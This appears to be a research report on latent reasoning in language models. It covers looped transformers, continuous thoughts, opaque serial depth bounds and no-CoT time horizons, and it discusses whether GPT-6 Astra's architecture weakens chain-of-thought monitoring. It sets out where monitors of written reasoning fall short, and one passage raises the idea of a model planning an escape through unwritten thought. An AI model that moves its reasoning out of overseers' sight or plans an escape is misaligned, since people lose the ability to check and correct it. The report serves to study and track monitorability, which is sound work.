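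Two studies of Huginn differ on how well direct decoding works at the last looped layer. In Lu and colleagues' tests, the logit lens decoded this layer's output directly to words such as "unity" and "friendships", whereas passing the output through Huginn's closing layers first produced digits. Wang and Reid found that direct decoding worked best at this layer. The studies used different prompts, and neither explains the discrepancy. Chen and colleagues trained probes on Ouro's hidden states to recognize correct solutions and unsafe answers. The probes became slightly less accurate as the number of loops rose from one to eight, even though the model's own stated judgements improved.

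The case that Ouro's intermediate results are readable is therefore strongest at the ends of its loops, especially for its next-token predictions. A monitor could record where the prediction changes between loops, but this wouldn't show why it changed. A looped model may be easier to read than an ordinary model of the same depth, but harder than one with the same number of stored layers and no loops, because the model without loops can take fewer steps without writing them out.

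### What continuous thoughts might contain

Coconut and its successors feed a hidden state forward in place of a reasoning token. This vector could hold one intermediate result, as a written token would, or several options at once. A model searching for a route through a network might carry

$$h = 0.5\,v_A + 0.3\,v_B + 0.2\,v_C$$

for three places it could visit next, where a written token would normally name only one. Fu and colleagues cite *Reasoning by Superposition* (2025), a theoretical paper on this idea. The vector might also have little effect, if the model works out the answer directly from the question.

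Lam-Muir describes the continuous thoughts in Coconut and CODI as partially decodable, but a state that decodes to three plausible words could represent either three options that the model is pursuing together or uncertainty about a single result. Researchers could test whether the answer depends on a thought by replacing it with one from another question. To show that the model is pursuing several options, they would also need to remove one option and find that only the computation based on it fails.

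Some designs determine in advance part of what the intermediate states contain. LIFT and DiscoLoop pass on a weighted average of token embeddings, which includes several options whenever the model is unsure. LOTUS trains each latent position to predict one token of a written solution, so its positions should contain readable intermediate results. But LOTUS also did better than answering immediately when it was trained without those targets, so its latent computation doesn't depend entirely on them.

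Fu and colleagues' language models feed back hidden states, averages of embeddings, or both. The average benchmark score was 49.3 with hidden states alone, 49.8 with averaged embeddings alone (a design called PonderLM) and 50.5 with both. The hidden states may therefore carry something useful that the averaged embeddings lack, but the differences are small and come from one training run per design.

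## Calculating how much serial computation can go unwritten

Before training a model, a researcher can estimate how long a chain of unwritten steps it could run, because this depends only on the model's design. Finding out what a hidden state contains requires experiments on a trained model.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure unwritten serial computation by counting elementary operations, using circuit depth from complexity theory. The more obvious measure, the number of layers that run between one written token and the next, works for comparing similar models, but nobody has defined a layer precisely. They ask whether a normalization step should count as a separate layer, and whether an attention layer is deeper than a single matrix multiplication. A developer could halve the layer count by describing every two layers as one, without changing the model.

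### Depth as a count of operations

In their circuits, each wire carries a number instead of a bit. A gate can add or multiply two numbers, pick the larger, or apply a function to a single number. Each gate counts as one step. Adding $n$ numbers takes $\log_2 n$ steps, rounded up, because the circuit can add them in pairs, like the merges in the swap tree.

Many circuits compute the same function, and the depth of a function $f$ is the depth of the shallowest one:

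$$\mathrm{Depth}(f) = \min_{C}\ \max_{P \text{ in } C}\ \mathrm{length}(P)$$

Here $C$ is a circuit that computes $f$, and $P$ is a path through it. The circuit's size can grow only polynomially with the model's number of parameters. Without this limit, a huge table with the right output for every input would count as a circuit, and some long computations would look shallow.

To calculate opaque serial depth, a researcher marks every point in the computation that people can interpret, including the prompt and the reply, then finds the deepest stretch of computation between one marked point and the next. If people can interpret every token of a transformer's reasoning, the opaque serial depth of a 10,000-token reply is no greater than the depth of its deepest single forward pass.

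The algorithm starts at a marked point and works backwards through everything the point depends on. At each operation, it adds that operation's depth to the largest total among its inputs, and it stops whenever it reaches another marked point. It repeats this for every marked point and keeps the largest total.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues demonstrate it on a network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output. Each hidden neuron ends with a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

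| Part of the network | Multiply by weights | Add up | ReLU | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Output | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

The first layer has nothing to add up because there is only one input. Each later sum has four terms and takes two steps, so the whole network has a depth of 9. With 1,024 neurons in each hidden layer, 256 times as many, each of these sums would take ten steps and the depth would be 25, less than three times as large.

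### The bounds for Gemma 3

Brown-Cohen and colleagues did the same calculation by hand for Gemma 3, a family of open Google models. The smallest of the four models they analysed has 1 billion parameters and 26 layers. In 22 of the layers, attention covers only the last 512 tokens, and each of these layers has a depth of 169 steps. Attention accounts for 71 of those steps, the feed-forward block for 28, four normalizations for 68, and the two additions to the residual stream for 2. Counting only layers would miss the normalizations, which add almost as many steps as attention.

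In the other four layers, attention covers the whole text of $T$ tokens, and the depth is $151 + 2\log_2 T$. Looking up the embedding, normalizing the final state and computing the token scores take another 48 steps. The total is

$$22 \times 169 + 4\,(151 + 2\log_2 T) + 48 = 4370 + 8\log_2 T$$

which comes to 4,490 for the longest text the model accepts, 32,768 tokens. Cutting the text to 1,024 tokens would save only 40 steps.

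A program that Brown-Cohen and colleagues released calculates a bound from a model's code within seconds, but its results are about 28% higher:

| Model | Layers | Longest text | Bound by hand | Bound by program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 32,000 tokens | 4,490 | 5,728 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 128,000 tokens | 6,206 | 7,958 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 128,000 tokens | 8,754 | 11,268 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 128,000 tokens | 11,662 | 14,856 |

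The program follows the code as written and misses simplifications. Suppose a neuron adds up six products and then adds a constant. The program counts one step for the products, three for the sum and one for the constant. But a sum of seven terms also takes three steps, so including the constant in the sum would save a step.

All these figures are upper bounds, because any working circuit gives a bound, while finding the shallowest one for a large network is probably intractable. An upper bound can still rule tasks out. If a task needs 5,000 sequential operations even in the best circuit, Gemma 3 1B can't do it in one pass. But the bound doesn't show that the model can do every task that needs 4,000. The operations are also tiny, mostly additions inside large sums, so a depth of 4,490 amounts to far fewer than 4,490 steps of reasoning.

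The program's result for mixture-of-experts models, which run only part of each feed-forward block for a given token, is hard to interpret. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated a depth of 4,096 for a model with 91 billion parameters, 11 billion of them active at a time, and compared it with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. They concluded that the mixture-of-experts design probably lowers depth. But their model had 28 layers and a text of 512 tokens, while Gemma had 48 layers and a text of 128,000 tokens, and these differences account for much of the gap in depth.

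Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, ran the program on the newer Gemma 4 models and got the opposite order. It calculated a depth of 21,235 for a mixture-of-experts model with 26 billion parameters and 13,750 for an ordinary model with 31 billion. Some of the 21,235 comes from a sorting step that groups tokens by expert for efficiency. The model later reverses the sort, so it adds no real depth, but the program counts it anyway. It is still plausible that mixture-of-experts models have lower depth, because experts add parameters side by side and so let a developer use fewer layers, but neither comparison tests this properly.

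### How depth grows in different architectures

For large models, how fast the depth grows matters more than its exact value, so the formulas in the table leave out constant factors. $L$ is the number of layers, $T$ is the number of tokens and $D$ is the length of the hidden states.

| Architecture | Growth of opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | $L(\log T + \log D)$ |
| Nonlinear recurrent network | $(L + T)\log D$ |
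| Looped transformer, $R$ loops, separate caches | $RL(\log T + \log D)$ |
| Transformer with $C$ continuous thoughts | $CL(\log T + \log D)$ |
| Any model with persistent opaque memory | no limit in terms of $L$, $T$ and $D$ |

In an ordinary transformer, an opaque path goes through each layer once, and each layer sums over $T$ positions in attention and $D$ entries in its matrix multiplications.

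In a recurrent network with nonlinear updates, each step of a path goes up one layer or right one token, so a path has at most $L + T$ steps, each with sums over $D$ entries. If the updates are linear, as in Mamba, a scan keeps the depth only moderately above a transformer's.

A looped transformer runs its layers $R$ times before it writes each token, which multiplies the depth by $R$. With a last-loop-only cache, the depth also grows in proportion to the number of generated tokens.

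Each continuous thought takes a full forward pass and feeds the next one, so $C$ thoughts multiply the depth by $C$. This formula applies only if people can't interpret the thoughts. Latent feedback multiplies the depth in the same way, with one pass for each generated token.

Persistent opaque memory means stored vectors that a model can read in later conversations. The model can read a vector, process it further and write it back any number of times, so any amount of unwritten computation may have gone into a stored result.

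### Which points count as interpretable

The choice of marked points can affect the result more than anything else in the calculation. DiffusionGemma, a text diffusion model that Google DeepMind released in June 2026, is an example. It starts with a block of 256 random tokens and improves them all together over up to 48 steps, instead of writing from left to right. Between steps, it passes on the current tokens and one vector per position, which is an average of token embeddings weighted by the model's predictions.

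Engels and colleagues calculated a depth of 608,016 for DiffusionGemma if the states between steps don't count as interpretable, and 23,571 if they do. The ordinary Gemma 4 model it is based on has a depth of 21,235 by the same method. DiffusionGemma is therefore either 28.6 times as deep as its relative or 1.1 times as deep. (The larger figure assumes all 48 steps, and the model usually stops after 12 to 16.)

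To decide between the two, they replaced each vector with a version that kept the probabilities of only a few tokens. The model did as well as before on programming, mathematics and science tests, whether the replacement kept the eight most probable tokens or only those with a probability of at least 3%. With the 3% rule, most of the remaining tokens matched or resembled the final token at that position or a nearby one. With the top eight, many were hard to interpret, because the model was often already sure of one token and the other seven were fairly arbitrary. This is good evidence that the vectors mostly carry guesses about the text. Engels and colleagues warn that a different training method, or a lot of reinforcement learning, could make these vectors much harder to read.

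Brown-Cohen and colleagues' experiment needs a finished model, but they also suggest judging a point by what the model was trained to produce there. If developers trained it to imitate human text at that point, or to write text that people rate highly, the tokens should mean roughly what they mean to people. The argument is weaker if training also rewards something else there. Like Korbak and colleagues, they expect current reasoning to remain interpretable but think much heavier reinforcement learning could change that.

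### A rule that applies before training

*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026), from the AI safety group Redwood Research, turned the argument from training into a fixed rule. A point counts as interpretable if the model first learned to produce human-understandable material there, such as text, code or images, and if developers haven't since added new kinds of output. This excludes Coconut's hidden states and the abstract tokens of *Thinking Without Words*. Gradients also must not flow back through the point during training, because they could reshape its contents in ways people can't understand.

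Developers also mustn't use the tokens as a code for something else. Suppose a model converts its top hidden state into a long passage of English, then converts the passage back into a hidden state and continues from it. If the conversion is nearly perfect, this is still latent feedback, even though it passes through text, so the passages don't count as written computation.

Prompting, ordinary reinforcement learning and training on another model's output do not change a point's status. A company can therefore calculate the depth from its plans for a model and consider it when deciding whether to train the model.

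The rule sometimes conflicts with Brown-Cohen and colleagues' judgement. Some methods feed the model an average of several token embeddings instead of one sampled token. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would still call these averages interpretable, since they consist of tokens and the model's training hasn't changed. Sheffield and colleagues exclude them because the model never received such averages in its initial training. For a model that takes 1,000 such steps in a row, the two readings differ by a factor of 1,000 in how much serial computation can go unwritten.

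Sheffield and colleagues also use more powerful gates, each of which can compute any function of two 32-bit numbers. A circuit can have up to $10^{26}$ gates. One gate can multiply two numbers by fixed weights, add the products and apply a ReLU. The example network with a depth of 9 would have a depth of 1, because it turns one number into one number, and a single gate can compute any such function. For Gemma 3 1B, the bound falls from 4,490 to 1,954, partly because the circuit computes most of the normalization alongside other operations. Depths from different methods are therefore not comparable.

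For a standard transformer with $L$ layers, hidden states of length $d$ and a text of $S$ tokens, the approximate depth is

$$L\,(4\lceil \log_2 d\rceil + \lceil \log_2 S\rceil + 17)$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, so for a text of 4,096 tokens the formula gives 32 × (48 + 12 + 17) = 2,464. A text 32 times as long raises this to 2,624, and doubling the number of layers would double it. If a model of this size used latent feedback over a reply of 10,000 tokens, its depth would be around 25 million.

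No open model with written reasoning has a depth above 17,000 by this measure. Sheffield and colleagues would be surprised if any closed one had more than twice that. Across open models, depth has grown roughly as the fourth root of the number of active parameters. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year and model size grows with it at the usual rate, depth will double only every three to four years.

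That forecast assumes that developers have no strong reason to build deeper models, but Vegesna and Dahal (2026) argue in *Computational depth is all you need* that they do. According to them, leading models have stayed at around 100 layers since GPT-3, while their language models kept improving with depth up to 128 layers at a fixed width. They project that greater depth would make training about three times as efficient at the largest training budgets. This projection extrapolates over six orders of magnitude of compute, but it gives developers a commercial motive to try deeper models.

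### Cases that fit the definition badly

DeepSeek-V4-Pro is much deeper by this measure than similar models. Each of its 61 layers twice runs a repeated normalization with a depth of 100, for 12,200 steps in total. Each normalization works on just 16 numbers and uses no learned weights, so it can't do any reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues call the result a flaw in their definition. Without these steps, the longest remaining path is 25% shorter. A company with a similar model could explain the exception without revealing much about its design.

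Kimi K3 is a less clear case. Its linear attention adds depth because even computing it in parallel takes extra steps. Sheffield and colleagues consider this somewhat concerning, though probably less so than the same depth from additional layers. They suggest that a better measure might weight each path by the amount of computation along it.

Some models use test-time training, which updates their weights while they process a text. An update could in principle make a result from the last layer available to the first layer at the next token, so Sheffield and colleagues count the updates as depth. They acknowledge that this is debatable for the simplest form, in which the model only learns to predict the text it has just read. They worry more about versions whose earlier training rewards updates that help with later predictions, because this directly teaches a model to store useful results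 in its weights. Updates between conversations don't count, because they aren't part of the computation that produces a reply.

Text diffusion models that pass on only tokens have a low depth under the rule. Sheffield and colleagues aren't comfortable with this, because they expect such models to reason less legibly. In an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, one step produces "The answer is 8" and the next produces "The answer is 7", so a reader can see that the answer changed but not why. Sheffield and colleagues consider it a reasonable alternative to limit how many tokens a model can produce at once, which would exclude these models. DiffusionGemma already counts as deep under their rule because of the vectors it passes on, regardless of what Engels and colleagues found in them.

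Depth is also a poor measure of unwritten computation in groups of models that exchange hidden states. If 1,000 agents work in parallel and share their results once, the longest path may only double, while the amount of unwritten computation behind the result grows by a much larger factor. Sheffield and colleagues propose tracking the total computation in such a group as a second measure.

### What a reported depth leaves open

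After the release of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that the depth of the company's leading models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's depth, and it is unclear from his statement whether the figure covers a single token or a whole reply. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* reproduces a comment in which Ryan Greenblatt, one of Sheffield's co-authors, raises the possibility that the depth is an adjustable setting that is low for now and easy to increase.

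Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) recommends that companies report the depth as a multiple of an open model's, calculated the same way, and include internal prototypes nearly as capable as the best models. Outside evaluators would verify these figures, if necessary by interviewing employees instead of inspecting the architecture.

Even a verified figure wouldn't show that a model's reasoning is readable. Under Sheffield and colleagues' rule, a chain of thought that turns into gibberish during reinforcement learning still counts as interpretable. They decided against requiring legible text, partly because companies couldn't know before training whether the text would be legible. They also feared that companies would train their models to write clean English, which could make the reasoning less honest. One way to check a finished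 model is to paraphrase its reasoning and see whether its performance drops. A drop may mean that the wording carried hidden information, but it can also have innocent causes, such as the loss of expressions of doubt in von Recum and colleagues' experiment.

A model doesn't necessarily use all of its depth. Vegesna and Dahal note that many layers of a transformer contribute very little to its prediction. They estimate how much depth a model uses by finding the layer where the prediction decoded with the logit lens comes close to the final one. The gap between available and used depth can be far wider in models with latent feedback. The full-bandwidth transformer's opaque depth grows with every token it generates, yet three parallel passes were enough to reproduce its cached states almost exactly.

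## Testing how far models reason without writing

Researchers measure how much of its depth a trained model can use by making it answer problems immediately, without written reasoning, and finding the difficulty at which it starts to fail.

Chess puzzles and lines of code have no obvious common scale of difficulty, so researchers measure difficulty by the time a person would need. A model's no-CoT time horizon is how long a person would need for tasks that the model solves 50% of the time without written reasoning. A model with a three-minute horizon has an even chance of solving a typical problem that takes a person three minutes.

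### Measuring the horizon

*Think Fast*, a paper from June 2026, measured this horizon for language models released since 2019. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, a follow-up by the same authors, describes the method again. The main test set contains 31 public benchmarks whose questions have very short answers. The benchmarks cover school exams, competition maths, sudoku, chess puzzles, and detecting sabotage in another AI's work, among other tasks. Six further benchmarks require longer output, such as a program, but still allow no written reasoning beforehand.

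The researchers correct each score for lucky guesses, give every benchmark the same weight, and fit a curve to the results. The curve amounts to

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^s}$$

where $p$ is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$, $h$ is the horizon, and $s$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h$, the chance is one half.

GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from before Astra, had a horizon of 3.0 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval of 50 seconds to 62 minutes. It solved all the arithmetic problems, 39% of the competition maths and 3% of the KenKens, number puzzles similar to sudoku. The researchers calculated such intervals by repeating the fit on thousands of random resamples of the data, so the width shows how much the result depends on which benchmarks and questions were included.

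Based on the trend up to April 2026, *Think Fast* gives a median forecast that horizons could exceed seven minutes by 2028. It predicts about 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

They also compared open-weight models with different numbers of layers. According to *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, by one of the paper's authors, the horizon doubled with each 1.3-fold increase in the number of layers. At that rate, a model with twice as many layers would have about six times the horizon. The author isn't very confident in the number because the comparison had several confounders. For example, deeper models usually have more parameters, so some of the gain may not come from depth.

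### One model at several depths

Looped models allow a cleaner test because researchers can change the depth without changing the weights. In November 2026 the American company Thinking Machines Lab released two models suited to this test.

The first, Inkling 2 Mini, has 24 layers and runs the middle 12 three times for each token, for an effective depth of 12 + 3 × 12 = 48 layers. It is a mixture-of-experts model with 26.4 billion parameters. Thinking Machines Lab reports in *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) that 3.4 billion parameters are active for each token, or 5.4 billion if repeated parameters are counted each time they are used. The model takes up about 20 gigabytes of memory and runs on a laptop.

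The second is a research version with a variable number of loops. According to its model card, as reproduced in Local Model Watch's *「TML-d24-varloop-research-GGUF」VLMモデル* (2026), layers 6 to 17 form the loop, and each extra pass adds about a billion active parameters. The model is 24 layers deep with one pass, 48 with three, and 72 with five.

The variable-loop model had a no-CoT time horizon of 16 seconds with one pass and 37 seconds with three. On a separate benchmark of serial reasoning, it kept improving up to ten loops, twice as many as it had trained with. That is unusual for a looped language model, since Prairie and colleagues found that extra loops stopped helping near the average number used in training, but they measured how well their models predicted ordinary text, where long chains of steps matter less.

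Extra passes also helped on tests of finding information spread through a long text, but not on tests of factual recall such as SimpleQA Verified. This is what one would expect if looping doesn't let a model store more facts.

Doubling the depth from 24 to 48 layers multiplied the horizon by about 2.3, compared with the factor of six implied by the *Think Fast* estimate. The comparison is rough, but it fits the expectation in *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* that repeating a layer lengthens the horizon less than adding a new one.

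Even the factor of 2.3 may exaggerate the benefit of looping. The variable-loop model performs very badly on some tasks with a single pass, as its scores on ordinary benchmarks show:

| Benchmark | 1 pass | 3 passes | 5 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (software tasks) | 0.7% | 47.4% | 48.2% |
| JobBench (office work) | 22.8% | 63.8% | 63.3% |
| BrowseComp (web research) | 29.4% | 65.7% | 71.0% |
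| MMMU Pro (questions about images) | 63.6% | 71.4% | 73.2% |

An ordinary 24-layer model, trained to answer after one pass, might do much better than this one in the first column. If so, some of the increase from 16 to 37 seconds could come from running the model closer to how it was trained. This can't explain the gains on serial reasoning between five and ten loops, because those added loops moved the model away from how it was trained.

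The model's written reasoning grew shorter as the number of loops rose, but it stayed legible. Its scores on tests of sabotage by AI agents showed no upward trend. Shorter reasoning could mean that the model had moved some steps into its hidden states, or that it made fewer mistakes and needed less checking. Thinking Machines Lab released the weights of both models, so other researchers can try to tell these explanations apart.

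A looped model can still write more than other models. Artificial Analysis found in *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer* (2026) that Inkling 2 Mini wrote about 152,000 tokens per task on its index of benchmarks. Qwen3.8 27B reached the same score with about 110,000.

### What is known about Astra's architecture

OpenAI has released no comparable details about GPT-6 Astra in the statements at the centre of the dispute. On 1 September 2026, two days before the model's release, the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI had built Astra with recurrent depth, another name for looping. It compared the technique to Geiping and colleagues' method and added that OpenAI was limiting its use to keep the written reasoning legible. The report relied on an anonymous source with knowledge of Astra's development, according to Hashim (2026)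 in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* Kahn (2026) reports in Fortune that OpenAI used the technique in only part of the model.

A few hours later, Pachocki said the depth of Astra's "computation graph" was within a factor of two of GPT-4's, but did not deny that Astra uses recurrence. When Hashim asked for more detail, OpenAI pointed to this statement.

Both accounts can be true, because a shallower stack that runs a few times can have about the same effective depth as GPT-4. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* guesses from Pachocki's statement that Astra makes three or four loops. That guess assumes Astra uses the reported technique, and it depends on GPT-4's depth, which is unpublished.

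### Astra on the *Think Fast* tests

Outsiders can still test what Astra does without writing. *Think Fast* ran its tests on Astra in September 2026 and confirmed that the model produced no reasoning tokens. The table compares some of Astra's scores with GPT-5.5's.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Chained lookups | 63% | 100% |
| Causal reasoning | 44% | 100% |
| ARC-AGI-1 (abstract puzzles) | 28% | 92% |
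| ARC-AGI-2 (harder abstract puzzles) | 1% | 55% |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
| Competition maths | 39% | 77% |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 64% | 89% |
| Crosswords | 14% | 24% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| Detecting sabotage from actions alone | 56% | 54% |

Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 benchmarks, with a median gain of 12 percentage points. The gains were largest on tasks that need several steps in sequence. In the chained lookups, where each answer leads to the next question, Astra made no errors even with ten lookups in a row.

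The test conditions differed slightly between the two models because Astra received a new system prompt telling it to answer from immediate recall, without planning or checking. The researchers say this helped bring out its unwritten reasoning, but they doubt that it affects the overall conclusion. The prompt is unlikely to have caused the jump from 1% to 55% on ARC-AGI-2, but it could have caused some of the smaller differences.

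Filler tokens still helped Astra on competition maths, raising its accuracy by 12 points when the prompt ended with a count to 500. Even a model that can run long chains of steps evidently benefits from more positions to compute in. On one strategy test, however, a count to ten lowered accuracy by 14 points.

### From scores to a horizon

Turning these scores into a time horizon was much harder because Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the 31 main benchmarks. When a model solves nearly every task, its scores don't indicate how long a task would have to be for the model to fail. The usual fit gave a horizon of 2.5 hours, with an upper limit far outside the range of the tests.

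The researchers therefore added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks that take people 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. This lowered the estimate to 18.7 minutes. They now estimate that the horizon is between eight minutes and an hour, and probably 15 to 40 minutes. The UK's AI Security Institute had estimated 30 minutes using maths problems alone.

A reader objected that the original curve did not predict the assumed failures, and asked what evidence justified them. The researchers answered that the original curve was uninformative too, and that Astra did badly even on some short puzzles, such as KenKens, so it would be surprising if it could do 32 hours of human work without writing anything. They also showed how much the median estimate depended on the choice of imaginary benchmarks. It was 1.6 hours with a single benchmark of 32-hour tasks, and 13 minutes with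 20 benchmarks starting at one hour.

The adjusted curve is a poor fit to the assumptions behind it. With $h$ at 18.7 minutes and $s$ at 0.55, it gives Astra a 26% chance on a two-hour task, although the researchers had assumed zero for such tasks. The curve is also so flat that Astra's success rate reaches 80% only on tasks that take people about a minute and a half or less.

Leaving out the benchmarks that Astra had mastered gave a horizon of 9.2 minutes. This is probably too low, since it excludes the tasks Astra is best at, but it is still longer than the seven minutes *Think Fast* forecast for 2028. The ratio of Astra's horizon to GPT-5.5's is hard to estimate because GPT-5.5's interval extends to 62 minutes. The scores on individual benchmarks are better evidence of a large improvement.

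The minutes are also a poor guide to how long Astra could plan in secret. A commenter on the results argued that even four minutes of unwritten thought would give a person ample time to consider an escape. But the same model's horizon was 15 seconds on KenKens and more than two hours on detecting sabotage from actions alone. A person may also spend minutes on arithmetic that a model can do in a few layers. A 20-minute horizon therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a model's hidden states contain anything close to 20 minutes of human thought.

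### Following a long calculation

LatentMathBench, another outside test from September 2026, measures difficulty in steps instead of minutes. Each prompt gives starting values for a few variables and then a random series of updates. With a = 6, b = 4 and c = 9, for example, the updates might be:

| Update | Result |
|---|---|
| b = a − b | 2 |
| c = c + b | 11 |
| a = c // a | 1 |

The sign // means division that drops the remainder. A note after each update reminds the model to work out the new value, but the model can write only the final answer. Each response was checked to confirm that it used no reasoning tokens. The test measures how many updates a model can handle with a 50% success rate.

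Astra managed about four times as many as GPT-5.6 Sol, the next best OpenAI model, and seven times as many as GPT-4. This seems hard to explain at first, because Astra is at most twice as deep as GPT-4.

The author then found a flaw in the test: on long problems with only one variable, Astra could sometimes predict the result from statistical patterns without doing all the steps. Multiplication and division make this easier because they produce some results more often than others. If a = 7 and b = 9, for instance, a // b is 0, and it would also be 0 for any smaller value of a, so the calculation that led to the 7 no longer matters.

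To remove these shortcuts, the author wrote two new versions. One consists only of swaps. The other uses addition, subtraction and XOR (which compares two numbers bit by bit), all of which can produce any value. Every model scored lower than on the original test, but Astra still did about three times as well as the others.

The author considers the XOR version with one variable the best test of serial calculation. Mixing XOR with addition prevents a model from just adding up all the numbers, as it could in a chain of plus and minus signs. The swap version is less strict because the tree method needs far fewer layers than there are swaps, so handling three times as many updates doesn't necessarily require three times the serial depth.

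Subramani also found Astra much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at answering multi-hop questions without chain of thought. Sol did badly on all the selected examples, while Astra did well on some and badly on others.

### Architecture or general capability

The reported looping could explain much of this pattern, because it adds serial depth and Astra improved most on tasks with many dependent steps. Sol's result on LatentMathBench was less than twice GPT-4's despite years of development between them, so Astra's fourfold lead over Sol looks abrupt. A change in design would be a natural cause.

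But looping can't be the whole explanation. GPQA Diamond requires specialist knowledge as well as reasoning, and the variable-loop model from Thinking Machines Lab didn't recall facts any better with more passes. Astra's 25-point improvement on GPQA suggests that it also has more knowledge or uses it better. A larger or better-trained model may also need fewer layers for each step. It could then complete more steps at the same depth, and Pachocki's figure would be correct but a poor guide to how far Astra can reason.

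Another possibility is that the figure covers only a single token and leaves out the depth that a shared cache can add over a whole reply. LatentMathBench wouldn't normally reveal such a cache, because its calculations are in the prompt.

If Astra has loops, OpenAI could largely settle the matter by running it with fewer and more of them, as Thinking Machines Lab did with its model. Older OpenAI models also differ from Astra in size, training data and architecture, so comparing them with Astra doesn't isolate the effect of loops.

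### What the two sides dispute

OpenAI holds that depth matters more than the name of the architecture. Pachocki wrote that the company cares deeply about monitoring chain of thought and wanted to prevent confused reporting from causing a race into "unmonitorability". Korbak and Balesni, who had argued for such monitoring in their position paper, made similar statements about Astra. Pachocki also acknowledged that monitoring is fragile and getting harder, for reasons that don't depend on architecture. OpenAI reported in its *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra that the model's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

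Raschka likewise sees little special about looping. Repeated layers add computation in the hidden states before the next token, just as ordinary layers do, and don't by themselves suppress written reasoning. A model with more passes may write fewer intermediate steps, but so may a larger model, such as GPT-5.6 Sol compared with the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna. The variable-loop model's shorter reasoning supports the claim that more passes can reduce the number of written steps. Raschka also thinks The Information's journalist may have misunderstood the method or meant a different one.

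Ryan Greenblatt wrote that if the report was true, it might be "the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". After Astra's release, Greenblatt said the model seemed able to solve hard competition maths without writing out its reasoning, according to Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026).

Greenblatt worried that OpenAI could easily increase the model's depth later. This is less of a concern with an ordinary transformer, which needs to be trained with more layers from the start to be deeper. Greenblatt also feared that the new design might make it attractive to build much deeper models next. Greenblatt asked OpenAI whether Astra's unwritten reasoning was already above the trend, and the outside tests suggest that it was. Greenblatt also asked whether a much deeper version would perform better, which is still unknown. The evidence from smaller models is mixed.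 The variable-loop model gained little on most ordinary benchmarks after three passes, but it continued to improve on serial reasoning up to ten.

Sheffield and colleagues at Redwood Research, where Greenblatt works, argue that tracking opaque serial depth across AI systems would be highly valuable. OpenAI also treats depth as the quantity to track, so the two sides are closer than the tone of the debate suggests. They disagree about how much a company should disclose and whether one approximate ratio is enough.

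Researchers also disagree about how much depth is too much. The safety researcher Fabien Roger proposed that a model still relies mainly on text if no path longer than 100,000 serial operations bypasses the text. By Roger's count, a pass through GPT-3 takes about 400 serial operations, so a model of that depth could make 250 loops per token and still qualify. Geoffrey Irving, another safety researcher, thinks such limits are far too high. Irving asked specialists in circuit complexity, who so far agree that a limit on depth is useful only if it is very low. On that view, a promise to write a token after every few hundred layers offers little protection.

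If Pachocki's figure is right, Astra strengthens Irving's case by showing that a model at most twice as deep as GPT-4 can follow several times as many steps without writing them down. A limit that seemed strict for older models may therefore allow much more unwritten reasoning in newer ones.
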